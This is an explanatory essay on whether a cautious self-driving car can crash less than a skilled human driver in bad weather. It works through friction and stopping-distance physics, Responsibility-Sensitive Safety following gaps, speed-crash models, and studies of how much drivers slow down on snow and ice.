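# Cautious self-driving in bad weather: whether a machine can be safer than a skilled human driver

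## What does it mean for a self-driving car to be cautious?

A self-driving car uses hardware and software to drive without a person's help. Such cars carry paying passengers in several American cities and have begun to reach places with snowy winters. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the American robotaxi company Waymo opened driverless rides in Denver in September 2026. The city gets about 56 inches of snow a year, but the company did not say whether its cars would drive in it. Engineers can make these cars cautious by programming them to give up speed for safety, so that they slow down in snow, keep a longer gap to the car ahead, and stay parked in the worst weather. One argument for the technology is that a machine that does this on every trip can be safer than a person who handles a car better but takes more chances.

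A car on a road covered in packed snow comes over a rise and meets a queue of stopped traffic. Packed snow gives tyres less than a third of the grip of dry asphalt, so the car needs about three and a half times as much road to stop from the same speed. A very skilled driver might arrive at normal speed and still avoid the last car in the queue by braking at the limit of the tyres' grip, easing off when they start to slide, and steering for the shoulder if there isn't enough room to stop. The driver could instead come over the rise slowly enough to stop with moderate braking. That requires deciding to slow down some seconds earlier, before the queue is visible, but it takes no special ability once the queue appears.

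Caution means driving slowly, and the *friction coefficient* (μ) helps make that precise. It is the maximum braking or cornering force the tyres can produce, divided by the car's weight. It is about 0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. On a level road, a car can slow down at no more than μ times the acceleration of gravity, or about 2 metres per second squared on packed snow, whether a person or a machine is driving. Braking and cornering share the same grip, so a car using most of its grip to get round a bend has little left for braking.

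The *safety margin* is the distance or time left over after the car has done what it must to avoid a crash. If the car in the snow stops 12 metres short of the queue, its margin was 12 metres. *Headway* is the time between the car ahead passing a point and the following car reaching it. At 50 km/h, a headway of two seconds is a gap of about 28 metres. Headway differs from margin because the car may need the whole gap to stop. If the car ahead hits something and stops dead, two seconds of headway at 50 km/h is just about enough on dry asphalt for a driver who reacts within a second, but far too little on ice.

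A *risk-averse* driver or machine gives bad outcomes more weight than they have in a simple average. Suppose the fast approach to the queue saves ten seconds on each of a thousand trips, but one of those trips ends in a crash that is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds. (This figure is invented, and far too low for a real crash.) The fast and slow approaches are then equally good on average, so a decision-maker who considers only averages has no reason to prefer either, while a risk-averse one takes the slow approach.

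### Where caution sits in the system

In the argument about caution, an *automated driving system* means the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, uses the term more broadly, for Levels 3 to 5 of its scale, including Level 3 systems, which need a person to take over when prompted. It also counts crash avoidance as part of the system's job, so the system is responsible for trying to avoid a collision on ice.

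A self-driving car's software uses sensor data to work out where the car is, what surrounds it and how other road users will probably move. The *planner* uses this information to choose the car's path and speed, and other software turns that choice into steering and braking. The *driving policy* is the rule, written by engineers or learned from data, that maps what the car perceives to what it does. A crude policy might be "If estimated grip falls below 0.3, drive no faster than 40 km/h and keep four seconds of headway." Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes more elaborate software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction.

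Handling and caution are largely separate pieces of engineering. A company could build low-level control that holds a slide as well as a rally driver, then combine it with a planner that leaves no safety margin. It could also combine ordinary control with a planner that leaves a wide margin, which is the kind of car the argument is about.

A self-driving system also has an outer limit, its *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed it to drive in. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the United Nations' technical rules would require manufacturers to describe this domain in terms of geography, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. In the European Union, a system that reaches the limit of this domain must bring the car to a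 *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. TNW noted that this makes the weather limit part of the car's legal approval rather than something the company alone decides.

The most cautious choice is therefore not to drive. A Waymo blog post (2019) opened with a father-in-law who used to ask his children how to drive on ice and taught them to answer "We don't!" ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company would stop rides there from 23 November, ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving. Such a decision falls outside the driving task. The standard definition, which ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explained for general readers, covers moment-to-moment and tactical driving but not strategic decisions such as whether to make the trip. This matters when counting crashes, because a fleet that stays off the road in the worst storms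 will have fewer storm crashes for a reason unrelated to how well or carefully it drives.

### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Many crashes in bad weather happen because a driver left too little margin for the available grip or the available view.
2. Margin is a choice more than a feat of handling.
3. People make that choice inconsistently.
4. A machine can make it the same way every time.

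Therefore a machine with ordinary handling can crash less than a skilled person.

Premise 2 distinguishes choosing a margin from handling the car. The closest published distinction, which is roughly the same, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety research body. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) uses a federal survey of more than 5,000 crashes and sorts the drivers' contributions to them into five groups. The "planning and deciding" group includes choices such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely. The "execution and performance" group includes failures of control, such as overcorrecting or picking the wrong evasive manoeuvre.

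The researchers then imagined automated cars that see better than people and are never drunk or asleep, but otherwise take the same risks as people do. Those cars would prevent 33% of the crashes. Errors in planning and deciding played a part in 41% of all the crashes, and errors in execution in 23% (one crash can involve both). IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) concluded that preventing the other 67% would require cars programmed to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

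This supports the general argument but doesn't establish whether it holds in bad weather. The survey covered crashes in all weathers, using files from 2005 to 2007. Most of the planning errors were speeding (23% of crashes) and illegal manoeuvres (15%), both of which can also happen in dry weather. Following too closely was recorded in only 3% of crashes, which suggests that longer gaps would have a limited benefit. However, the survey included only crashes in which someone called an ambulance and at least one vehicle needed a tow, so it probably missed most of the minor shunts that short gaps cause.

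### What each premise needs

The claim that many bad-weather crashes come from too little margin is hard to test because causes are hard to count, as one file from the same survey shows. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes a 1993 Toyota Camry that was going downhill round a bend in the rain, near the 40 mph limit, when it ran into standing water a quarter of an inch deep. It aquaplaned, spun across the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. At that speed the driver had no margin. But the rear tyres had no tread left, and investigators recorded the tyres as the critical reason for the crash, with "too fast for conditions" as an associated factor. The crash should probably count as evidence for the claim, since a slower car might well have kept its grip even on those tyres, but a tally of critical reasons alone would miss it.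 Testing the claim requires crash files that record speed, grip and view, along with some judgement of whether a slower car would have avoided the crash.

The claim that safety margin depends more on choice than on handling skill needs two kinds of evidence. One is a physics calculation of how much a given cut in speed helps compared with perfect braking from the higher speed. The other is studies of whether drivers who handle cars better crash less. If training in skid control sharply reduced winter crashes, that would be evidence against the claim.

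Showing that human drivers are inconsistent requires measuring how much speeds and following distances in snow, rain or fog vary between drivers and, ideally, how much they vary for the same drivers between good days and days when they are running late. Evidence that people slow down too little on average is not enough, because everyone could be making the same modest mistake, which a road sign might fix.

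The premise that a machine drives consistently deserves the most suspicion, even though it looks like the safest one. Engineers have long assumed something like this. *Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017) reproduced a comparison, dating back to a 1951 list by Paul Fitts, in which machines are highly consistent while people vary and tire. Waymo calls its cars' responses to low traction "consistent and thoroughly tested", but that is the company's own description. The new UN rules also push towards a fixed policy, since they don't let a system rely on rewriting itself through learning as it drives, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones. Unless the maker updates it, then, a car should follow the same rule from one day to the next.

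But a car following a fixed rule makes the same choice only when it gets the same input. In 2017, Schoettle listed heavy rain, snow and fog among the conditions that degrade cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as well as human eyesight, and rated machines worse than people at reading ambiguous patterns. Sensors and software have improved a great deal since then, but the car's choices still depend on what it detects. Whenever it mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, it will follow its rule for wet asphalt.

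A self-driving car can be consistent without being cautious. If its policy sets the speed too high for freezing rain, every car in the fleet will drive too fast on the same night. Showing that the car is cautious therefore requires evidence not only that it behaves consistently, but also that it can tell when the road is slippery or its view is poor, and that it then keeps a good safety margin.

If the premises are sound, they show only that a cautious machine of ordinary ability can be safer than a skilled driver. Determining whether any machine on the road actually is safer requires crash records, which are of little use until we specify which human driver we are comparing it with.

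### Four drivers to compare with

Most crash statistics describe the *average driver*, who is also the easiest standard for a machine to beat. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving cars, points out that the average includes people who have the skills to be competent but are not always careful, and people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. A machine could be safer than this average simply because it doesn't drink. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, has warned that such aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. The mix of drivers may also change in snow, as some people stay at home.

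The *sober and attentive driver* is a harder test. Waymo uses a computer model of one, called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company fitted the model's response times to people who were looking at the road when a conflict began, and how changing one parameter makes the modelled driver quicker or slower, much like picking a different percentile of the population. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that when this driver brakes, the deceleration builds at a steady rate up to a maximum. All of this describes the response once a conflict has begun, so in the snow scene it covers the driver's reaction to the queue but not the speed at which the car came over the rise, which a cautious driver would have kept low.

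The *highly skilled driver* can brake and steer at the limit of grip and recover from a slide that would put most people in a ditch. This skill doesn't determine how fast the person drives, and someone who can rescue a car from a skid may be more willing to risk one. The argument's conclusion is about this driver, but the argument works only if the driver also has the ordinary human habit of leaving too little room on some days.

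A *skilled and cautious driver* handles the car as well as a merely skilled one and always leaves enough room. Regulators have settled on a less demanding standard. In Britain, the legal benchmark for safe human driving is "careful and competent", according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, and the UK government proposes to apply it to machines too. Its draft principles include adapting to road and weather conditions and keeping safe margins. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 also require performance at least equal to a competent human driver's, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). When the British government asked for views on what "careful and competent" means in practice, it received lists of good behaviour but no clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority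 uses a more specific benchmark to assess automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The argument does not show that a machine would be safer than a driver who is both skilled and cautious on every trip, because it assumes that human drivers are inconsistent. To be safer than such a driver, a machine with ordinary handling would need some other advantage, such as quicker reactions or sensors that see further through fog. How much this limits the argument depends on how many such drivers there are, and on whether they are still skilled and cautious at the end of a long drive in the snow.

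## How much slower must a car go on a slippery road?

A car that has to stop covers ground in two stages. While the driver or the software is still reacting, the car carries on at its full speed v, so in a reaction time t it travels a distance vt. Then the brakes act. The tyres can produce a force of at most μmg, where m is the car's mass and g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). That force has to absorb the car's energy of motion, ½mv². Setting force times distance equal to energy gives a braking distance of v²/(2μg), so the whole stopping distance is

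d = vt + v²/(2μg)

The mass cancels out, so a heavy car needs no more road than a light one with the same grip. Speed appears in both terms, and in the second it is squared. For a car doing 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and a reaction time of one second, the formula gives these distances:

| Surface | μ | Reacting | Braking | Total | Speed that would stop in 28 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m | 50 km/h |
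| Packed snow | 0.2 | 14 m | 49 m | 63 m | 31 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 14 m | 98 m | 112 m | 23 km/h |

The last column gives one answer to how much slower to go. To stop on packed snow in the same distance as on dry asphalt, a driver has to slow to about 31 km/h. Snow reduces grip by more than two thirds, but the driver has to reduce speed by only three eighths, because braking distance falls with the square of speed.

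### How slippery is snow?

The friction values in the table are round numbers, and friction on real roads varies widely around them. Finland's public road-weather service reports values from 0.09 to 0.82, according to *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025). For ice, crash investigators have usually used 0.10, a value for a locked, sliding wheel. Macnabb, Baerg and colleagues (1996), in *Tire/Ice Friction Values*, tested winter roads for three years and ran controlled tests in an ice arena with different tyres, temperatures and ice textures. They found large percentage variations in friction and warned investigators to choose the figure with care.

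Much of the spread comes from the tyres. In *Test av åretruntdäck* (a Swedish test of all-season tyres), Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues (2023) measured repeated stops by a Volvo XC60 on a Finnish test track and a Swedish racing circuit. On packed snow, an unstudded Nordic winter tyre slowed the car at 3.7 to 4.2 metres per second squared, a friction coefficient of about 0.4, which is twice the value in the table. On ice, the same tyre's coefficient was a little over 0.2. Braking distances with two summer tyres were on average 112% longer than with the Nordic tyre on snow and 73% longer on ice, which implies coefficients of about 0.2 and 0.12. On dry asphalt the order reversed, and the braking distance was 32% longer with the Nordic tyre than with the better summer tyre.

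So 0.2 and 0.1 are pessimistic for a car on good winter tyres on a test track, and about right for a car on summer tyres there. They may also be about right for winter tyres on a worse surface. Tests on these tracks use hard-packed snow, which grips relatively well, rather than slush, because slush changes as cars drive over it. Yet of the Swedish winter deaths that Hjort and colleagues cite from loss-of-control crashes in cars without stability control, 31% happened on slush, compared with 16% on snow and 40% on ice.

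All-season tyres approved for winter use needed 14% more distance to stop than the Nordic tyre on snow and 32% more on ice. *Not roadworthy* (2023), a summary by VTI, the Swedish road research institute that ran the tests, concluded that their traction on ice was too poor for Swedish winter roads. Grip on snow was also a poor predictor of grip on ice. Of the three Central European winter tyres tested, the best on snow was the worst on ice. A car's measurements of its own braking on snow are therefore little help in predicting how it will brake on the next icy bridge.

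Maintenance standards give some idea of how much grip a cleared road offers. *Winter Maintenance Performance Measurement Using Friction Testing* (Zein, 2009) reported that Sweden required friction coefficients between 0.20 and 0.35, depending on temperature, precipitation and the class of road. Norway required crews to bring busy roads up to 0.4 within a set time, but accepted 0.15 or 0.25 on quieter ones. The two countries' figures aren't directly comparable, since each measures friction with its own devices and methods. Still, they suggest that grip can halve when a driver turns off a main road.

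### Skill against caution

A driver on packed snow at 50 km/h who reacts in one second and uses all of the available grip needs 63 metres to stop. Reacting half a second sooner would save 7 metres. A driver who uses only 80% of the grip needs 75 metres, about 12 metres more, though anti-lock brakes now remove much of that difference for anyone who presses the pedal hard. Slowing to 35 km/h before the hazard appears would save the first driver 29 metres.

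It is fairer to give the expert both advantages at once. An expert driving at 50 km/h stops in 56 metres with a half-second reaction and perfect braking. An ordinary driver who takes a second to react and wastes a fifth of the grip stops in 40 metres from 35 km/h, and only has to slow to about 42 km/h to match the expert's stopping distance.

The choice of 35 km/h is somewhat arbitrary, and a large enough cut in speed will save more distance than any amount of skill. But even slowing from 50 to 45 km/h saves the first driver 11 metres, more than the quicker reaction does. Slowing down also still saves the most with better tyres. If the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, as the Nordic tyre could, the stopping distance from 50 km/h falls to 38 metres. Reacting half a second sooner still saves 7 metres, perfect braking now saves 6, and slowing to 35 km/h saves 16.

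When there isn't enough room to stop, the result is worse than these distances suggest. If the last car in the queue is 34 metres away, a car doing 35 km/h, with a one-second reaction and braking as hard as the grip allows, just stops in time. A car doing 50 km/h with the same reaction and braking hits the queue at about 39 km/h, faster than the slower car was going before it braked.

Slowing down also protects against misjudging the surface. If the snow turns out to be ice, the car doing 35 km/h needs 58 metres to stop, still less than the 63 metres the faster car needs on snow. On ice the faster car needs 112 metres, and no braking technique will make up the difference. This is probably the best physical reason for the premise that a safety margin comes more from choosing a lower speed than from skilled handling. An expert who also slowed to 35 km/h could stop on the snow in 29 metres.

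### The gap to the car ahead

Most of the time the nearest obstacle is another moving car, which needs some road to stop as well. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out the gap this requires. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driving-automation technology, and they called their set of rules *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the minimum safe gap is

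d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ. The formula assumes the worst about that interval, namely that the rear car is speeding up at a rate a when the trouble starts. The first two terms are the distance it covers before it begins to brake, and v + aρ is the speed it has reached by then. The third term is its braking distance if it brakes at a rate b, the *least* braking it can be relied on to produce. The last term is the distance the front car travels while braking at B, the *hardest* braking the rear car has to allow for.

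Under the rule, once the gap falls below d, the rear car may do anything for a time ρ except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that the rule is both safe and optimal for motion along the lane.

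If both cars are doing 50 km/h, the rear car holds its speed during a one-second response, and both brake equally hard, the two braking distances cancel. That leaves only vρ, the 14 metres the rear car travels before it brakes. The cars need the same 14-metre gap on dry asphalt and on sheet ice, because ice lengthens both braking distances by the same amount. This looks like a reason not to keep a longer gap in snow.

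A one-second gap is too short when the front car has more grip than the rear car. Suppose the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a patch where salt has worked, while the rear car, still on packed snow, manages only 2. The front car stops in 24 metres. The rear car travels 14 metres before it starts braking and another 48 while braking, so the gap has to be 38 metres, or 2.7 seconds. Different tyres can cause nearly the same mismatch on a uniform road. On the snow that Hjort and colleagues tested, a car on Nordic tyres braked about twice as hard as one on summer tyres.

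The driver behind usually can't see which case applies. If each car's grip could be anything from 2 to 4, the safe gap is the one for the worst pairing, even though on most days the two cars would brake about equally. This uncertainty adds v²/2 × (1/b − 1/B) to the gap. The extra distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing down shrinks it. At 35 km/h the same mismatch needs a gap of 22 metres instead of 38.

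Friction also matters when the rear car is catching up. If it is doing 60 km/h behind a car doing 50, and both can brake equally hard, it needs a gap of about 23 metres on dry asphalt and 38 on packed snow. Friction matters too when the front car hits something and stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Guarding against that means setting B to infinity, which removes the last term and treats the car ahead as already stationary. At 50 km/h, with braking at 2 metres per second squared, the required gap is then 62 metres, or 4.5 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this setting because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They wanted regulators to set reasonable parameter values, and noted that these could differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

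Much therefore depends on the choice of b, the assumed braking rate. The proof holds for any value the engineers choose, but the road may not have enough grip for the car to brake that hard. A car that relies on braking at 2 metres per second squared has no guarantee on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, where it can brake at only half that rate.

### Stopping within the view

A following rule is no help with a hazard that the car hasn't seen yet. In fog, or just before the top of a rise, a stopped vehicle may come into view at a distance S. The car can avoid it by braking alone only if its stopping distance is no greater than S:

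vt + v²/(2μg) ≤ S

Solving for speed gives the fastest the car may go:

v = √((μgt)² + 2μgS) − μgt

If fog hides a stopped car until it is 50 metres away, a driver with a one-second reaction time can stop before hitting it from at most about 73 km/h on dry asphalt, 44 km/h on packed snow and 32 km/h on ice. The safe speed depends on both visibility and grip, so a driver who considers only one of them will go too fast. The limit on dry asphalt also assumes emergency braking, and stopping gently or with room to spare requires a lower speed.

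The rule assumes that the hazard is standing still. On a single-track road, the hazard in the fog may be an oncoming car, and the two cars' combined stopping distances then have to fit into the same 50 metres. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add the two distances together in their safe-distance formula for cars approaching each other. If each car has 25 metres to stop, the limit drops to 46 km/h on dry asphalt and 29 km/h on packed snow.

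Quick reactions and good braking raise these limits only a little, so the car must already be within them when a hazard appears. The five basic rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety include being careful where visibility is limited and not hitting the car in front.

### From speed to injuries

Stopping distances describe single emergencies. To measure how much speed matters over many trips, researchers compare crash numbers before and after traffic speeds change. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) combines 31 estimates from such comparisons for injury crashes and 18 for deaths. All came from places where a speed limit or its enforcement had changed but the road itself had not.

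They fitted two models. In the *power model*, the number of crashes changes with the ratio of the new speed to the old one, raised to a fixed exponent. Their best estimates of the exponent were 3.9 for injury crashes and 5.5 for deaths. In the *exponential model*, what counts is the difference in km/h, and each km/h changes the number of injury crashes by about 6% and the number of deaths by about 8%. Both fitted the data very well, but they disagree about large cuts at low speeds:

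| Change in mean speed | Injury crashes, power model | Injury crashes, exponential model | Deaths, power model | Deaths, exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 45 km/h | −34% | −26% | −44% | −33% |
| 50 to 35 km/h | −75% | −59% | −86% | −70% |

The second row is less reliable. Most of the changes in mean speed that Elvik and colleagues collected were smaller than 10 km/h, so both models have less data behind their estimates for a drop of 15 km/h. The more modest figures are still large for a change that requires no spending on equipment or training.

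The figures describe the average speed of all traffic, but a cautious self-driving car chooses only its own speed. Elvik and colleagues checked whether the relation also holds for individual drivers by reanalysing three Australian studies that compared the speeds of crashed cars with those of other cars. The relation had the same shape and was perhaps slightly weaker. However, those studies didn't control for what sort of person was driving, and people who drive fast may take other risks too.

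The new exponent for injury crashes is nearly double the 2.1 that Elvik reported in 2013. One explanation the researchers offer is that stability control and emergency brake assistance have increased the effect of speed on crash risk. Where an older car might have crashed at either 50 or 55 km/h, a modern one may just avoid the crash at 50. If so, better control at the limit of grip increases the safety benefit of slowing down. But the evidence comes from a handful of studies, and the researchers warn against reading too much into them.

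Neither model has a term for friction. Cutting speed from 50 to 35 km/h shortens stopping distance by 11 metres on dry asphalt and 29 metres on packed snow, which suggests that the benefit could be greater in snow, but the crash data can't confirm this. The literature review *Friction measurement methods and correlation between road friction and traffic safety* found several studies in which crash risk on bare roads rose dramatically once friction fell below a threshold. It found few estimates for winter roads, and those were unreliable, partly because drivers change their behaviour when the road looks or feels slippery.

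### What the formulas leave out

The calculations so far are for a straight, level road. In a bend, the tyres also have to push the car sideways, and the fastest the car can go without sliding off is √(μgR), where R is the radius of the bend. For a radius of 50 metres, that is 67 km/h on dry asphalt, 36 km/h on packed snow and 25 km/h on ice. Even at 30 km/h on the snowy bend, cornering leaves only about 70% of the full braking force available.

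Going downhill reduces a car's braking in proportion to the slope. On a 5% gradient, a friction coefficient of 0.2 is effectively 0.15, and the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows from 63 to 79 metres. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, the same gradient increases it from 112 to about 210 metres. On a 10% gradient with that coefficient, even perfect braking can't slow a moving car.

The formulas also treat the car as a point that keeps facing forwards. A real car can slip sideways or spin, for instance when the wheels on one side are on ice and those on the other are on asphalt. Stability control is designed to limit this. Some more detailed models also leave out these movements. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates winter braking for synthetic driving videos with a model that tracks wheel slip and the load on each axle, but the model represents only forward motion, vertical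 motion and pitch.

Finally, there may be a car behind. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the rear driver responsible for keeping the gap, but that driver may have summer tyres and be following one second back. A car that brakes early and gently gives the driver behind more time to respond than one that brakes as hard as its tyres allow.

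## Do people slow down enough in snow, rain and fog?

Most people slow down on snowy roads, but not enough to make up for the loss of grip. Studies using detectors in the road, roadside cameras and in-car recorders usually find that traffic is 5 to 15% slower on snow or ice than on a dry road. It is harder to show that individual drivers are inconsistent, because detectors in the road can't identify the same driver on different days.

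### Speeds and gaps on real roads

*Modelling speed behaviour in rural highways* (Yasanthi, Mehran and Alhajyaseen, 2021) used 15 months of records, covering about 1.55 million vehicles, from a straight, level stretch of highway in Alberta, Canada, with a limit of 110 km/h. A weather station stood about 150 metres from the speed detector, and traffic was light enough for most drivers to choose their own speed. The mean speed was 112 km/h on a dry road in daylight, with the temperature a little below freezing. Across 44 combinations of weather and road surface, the lowest mean was 102 km/h, when the station detected ice and light snow was falling.

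If the driver takes one second to react, a car doing 112 km/h on dry asphalt needs about 102 metres to stop. To stop in the same distance, the driver would have to slow to 65 km/h on packed snow or 47 km/h on ice. Even on test-track snow with good Nordic tyres, the driver would have to slow to about 89 km/h. The Alberta drivers slowed by 10 km/h, which is too little in all three cases, although we can't tell from an ice warning how much grip there was, and parts of the lane may have been bare.

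A Norwegian study by Kvernland (2013) avoids that problem because it included friction measurements. According to Hjelkrem (2016), in *Heavy Vehicle Following Behavior*, Kvernland recorded speeds at several points on a straight road leading into a bend. Drivers slowed most just before the bend, but none of the reductions fully made up for the lost friction. *Effects of weather controlled variable speed limits and warning signs* reports speed drops of a similar size from loop detectors in Finland. The table adds figures from Agarwal and colleagues (2005), whom Hjelkrem also cites.

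| Road and conditions | Drop in mean speed |
|---|---|
| Finland, bad weather and road conditions | 6.3 km/h |
| Finland, with slippery-road signs lit | 9.3 km/h |
| Alberta, ice detected and light snow | 10 km/h (9%) |
| Norway, snow, approaching a bend | 4.6–12.2% |
| Norway, ice, approaching a bend | 5.9–13.9% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, heavy snow | 11–15% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, heavy rain | 4–7% |

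Drivers come closer to slowing down enough in rain. If a wet road lowers the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.5, a car doing 80 km/h has to slow by about 12% to keep the same stopping distance. Kvernland found that drivers hardly slowed on wet roads, but another study in Hjelkrem's review found that they slowed by 11%.

Keeping the dry-road stopping distance is a strict standard. On a straight, nearly empty highway a driver can often see several hundred metres ahead, and someone who keeps a big margin on dry days can lose some of it and still have room to stop.

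One Norwegian data set may include drivers who slowed down enough. Hjelkrem and Ryeng (2016), in *Driver behaviour data linked with vehicle, weather, road surface, and daylight data*, describe a two-lane road with an 80 km/h limit, where a camera photographed the surface about every ten minutes. They sorted the photos by hand into dry, wet, snow-covered, and snow with bare wheel tracks. They then analysed 67,723 vehicles travelling less than five seconds behind another. For each vehicle, they multiplied speed by weight, divided by the time gap, and took a low result as a sign that the driver felt at risk.

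Speed times weight was 42% lower for cars on fully snow-covered roads on clear nights than for cars on dry roads by day. If the cars weighed the same on average, they slowed by about as much as packed snow requires, and by far more than the other studies found. But the figure comes from at most 229 vehicles, and this measure can't distinguish slower cars from lighter ones. Where the snow had bare wheel tracks, the drop was 12% across more than a thousand vehicles, in line with the other studies.

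Drivers adjust their gaps less reliably than their speeds. Judging from the Norwegian figures, the average gap at night on the road with wheel tracks grew from about 2.4 seconds to 2.8. At 70 km/h, a car that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 3.4 seconds behind one that can brake at 4. Rämä (2001), in *Effects of weather-controlled variable message signing on driver behaviour*, cites Finnish measurements in which winter conditions barely changed headways.

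Most of the evidence on how drivers differ comes from Alberta. The standard deviation of speeds, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean, was 6.5 km/h in normal conditions. It was generally higher when the station detected ice, and reached 20 km/h on nights with light frozen precipitation and air just above freezing. If speeds followed the bell curve that Yasanthi and colleagues fitted, about one driver in six on those nights was going faster than 126 km/h and another one in six slower than 86 km/h, which is a dangerous mix on an icy road.

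The most extreme values may be unreliable because rare weather gives small samples. For one kind of snowy night, the same method produced a spread of 0.4 km/h, which seems too small for real traffic. In the conditions with the lowest mean speed, the spread was no wider than normal, so drivers can sometimes slow down to similar speeds.

### Crashes rise more than deaths

Drivers crash more often per kilometre in bad weather than on dry roads, so they don't fully make up for the conditions. Qiu and Nixon (2008) pooled 34 papers and found that snow could raise the crash rate by 84% and the injury rate by 75%, according to Hjelkrem. In a meta-analysis of Norwegian studies, the risk was 1.3 times the dry-road level on wet roads, 1.5 times on slush and 2.5 times on snow or ice.

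Finnish estimates are far higher. Rämä cites an injury-crash risk more than nine times the dry-road level on snow and 20 times on ice. Nobody knows very well how many kilometres people drive on ice, which probably explains much of the disagreement and is why Rämä calls the estimates approximate. Contrary to the general pattern, Karlaftis and Yannis (2010) found fewer crashes as rain got heavier, and suggested that southern European drivers unused to wet roads had slowed down.

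Deaths follow a different pattern. Eisenberg and Warner (2005) found that snowy days had more non-fatal injury crashes than dry days but fewer fatal ones. The national figures from FHWA, the US highway agency, lean the same way. Between 2019 and 2023, bad weather was present in about 13% of crashes that caused only damage, 11% of injury crashes and 9% of fatal ones. (These shares describe the weather at the time, whether or not it caused the crash.)

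The most likely explanation is that people slow down enough to make crashes milder but not enough to prevent them. A car that slides into another at 40 km/h instead of 50 still adds to the crash count, but the people involved are more likely to survive. In Elvik and colleagues' models, deaths also fall faster than injury crashes as traffic slows. Some people also stay home, which lowers the daily count of every kind of crash.

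Eisenberg and Warner also found that the first snowy day of the winter was deadlier than later ones. Drivers may need to relearn how a slippery road feels, but some will still be on summer tyres, and daily crash counts can't separate the two effects.

Some of the extra crashes in bad weather may have had causes other than too little safety margin. Druta's *Utilization of SHRP2 NDS Adverse Weather Data to Evaluate Driver's Behavior* examined bad-weather crashes and near-crashes recorded by instrumented cars in six American states. The drivers had slowed less than expected and were not aware of slick roads. Druta lists unsafe speed adjustment as a critical factor but also concludes that speed and headway were not major causes of the crashes, and these findings are hard to reconcile. Some of the events came from inattention or unsafe overtaking. About 90% of the crashes were minor, and 40% of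 the low-speed incidents happened at 35 km/h or less. The study is some of the best evidence against the premise that bad-weather crashes are mostly caused by too little safety margin, although the recordings held little data from before each event.

### Why drivers misjudge the road

Many drivers don't know when the road is slippery. In a Finnish study that Rämä cites (Heinijoki, 1994), only 14% of drivers on slippery roads judged them to be slippery, and more than half thought the grip was normal. Other drivers might knowingly accept the extra risk because they have to get to work.

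Sihvola (2009), in *Driver assessment of road weather conditions and road weather information*, found much the same thing over a decade later. Interviewers questioned 308 drivers at service stations and roadsides near automatic weather stations in the winter of 2007–2008. About half rated the road slippery or very slippery, whether or not the station's sensors showed a slippery surface. When the sensors did show one, a third of drivers called the road almost non-slippery. A weather station measures only a small patch of road, so some drivers who disagreed with its readings may have been right about the road they had just driven. But if drivers could judge grip by eye, their ratings should still have shifted with the readings.

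One reason drivers don't slow down enough is that ice can look like water. Hjelkrem and Ryeng couldn't tell from their photographs whether a wet-looking road near freezing was wet or icy, and they noted that drivers would have the same difficulty. Rämä adds that people revise a first impression too slowly. A driver who sets out on a well-gritted road may still assume good grip on an untreated bridge.

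Experience corrects the error slowly, because most risky trips end well. Suppose the chance of an injury crash is one in 100,000 on an ordinary trip (an invented figure) and 20 times higher on ice. A driver who makes 50 icy trips a winter would average one such crash every hundred winters. Each safe arrival makes the speed seem fine. Drivers can get better feedback by braking gently on an empty stretch to test the surface, as some of the Finnish drivers who saw a slippery-road sign reported doing.

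Drivers also take cues from the speed of other traffic, which is a poor guide if nobody else has noticed the ice either. Speed measurements can't reveal how much drivers copy each other, because drivers going the same speed may have each chosen it independently.

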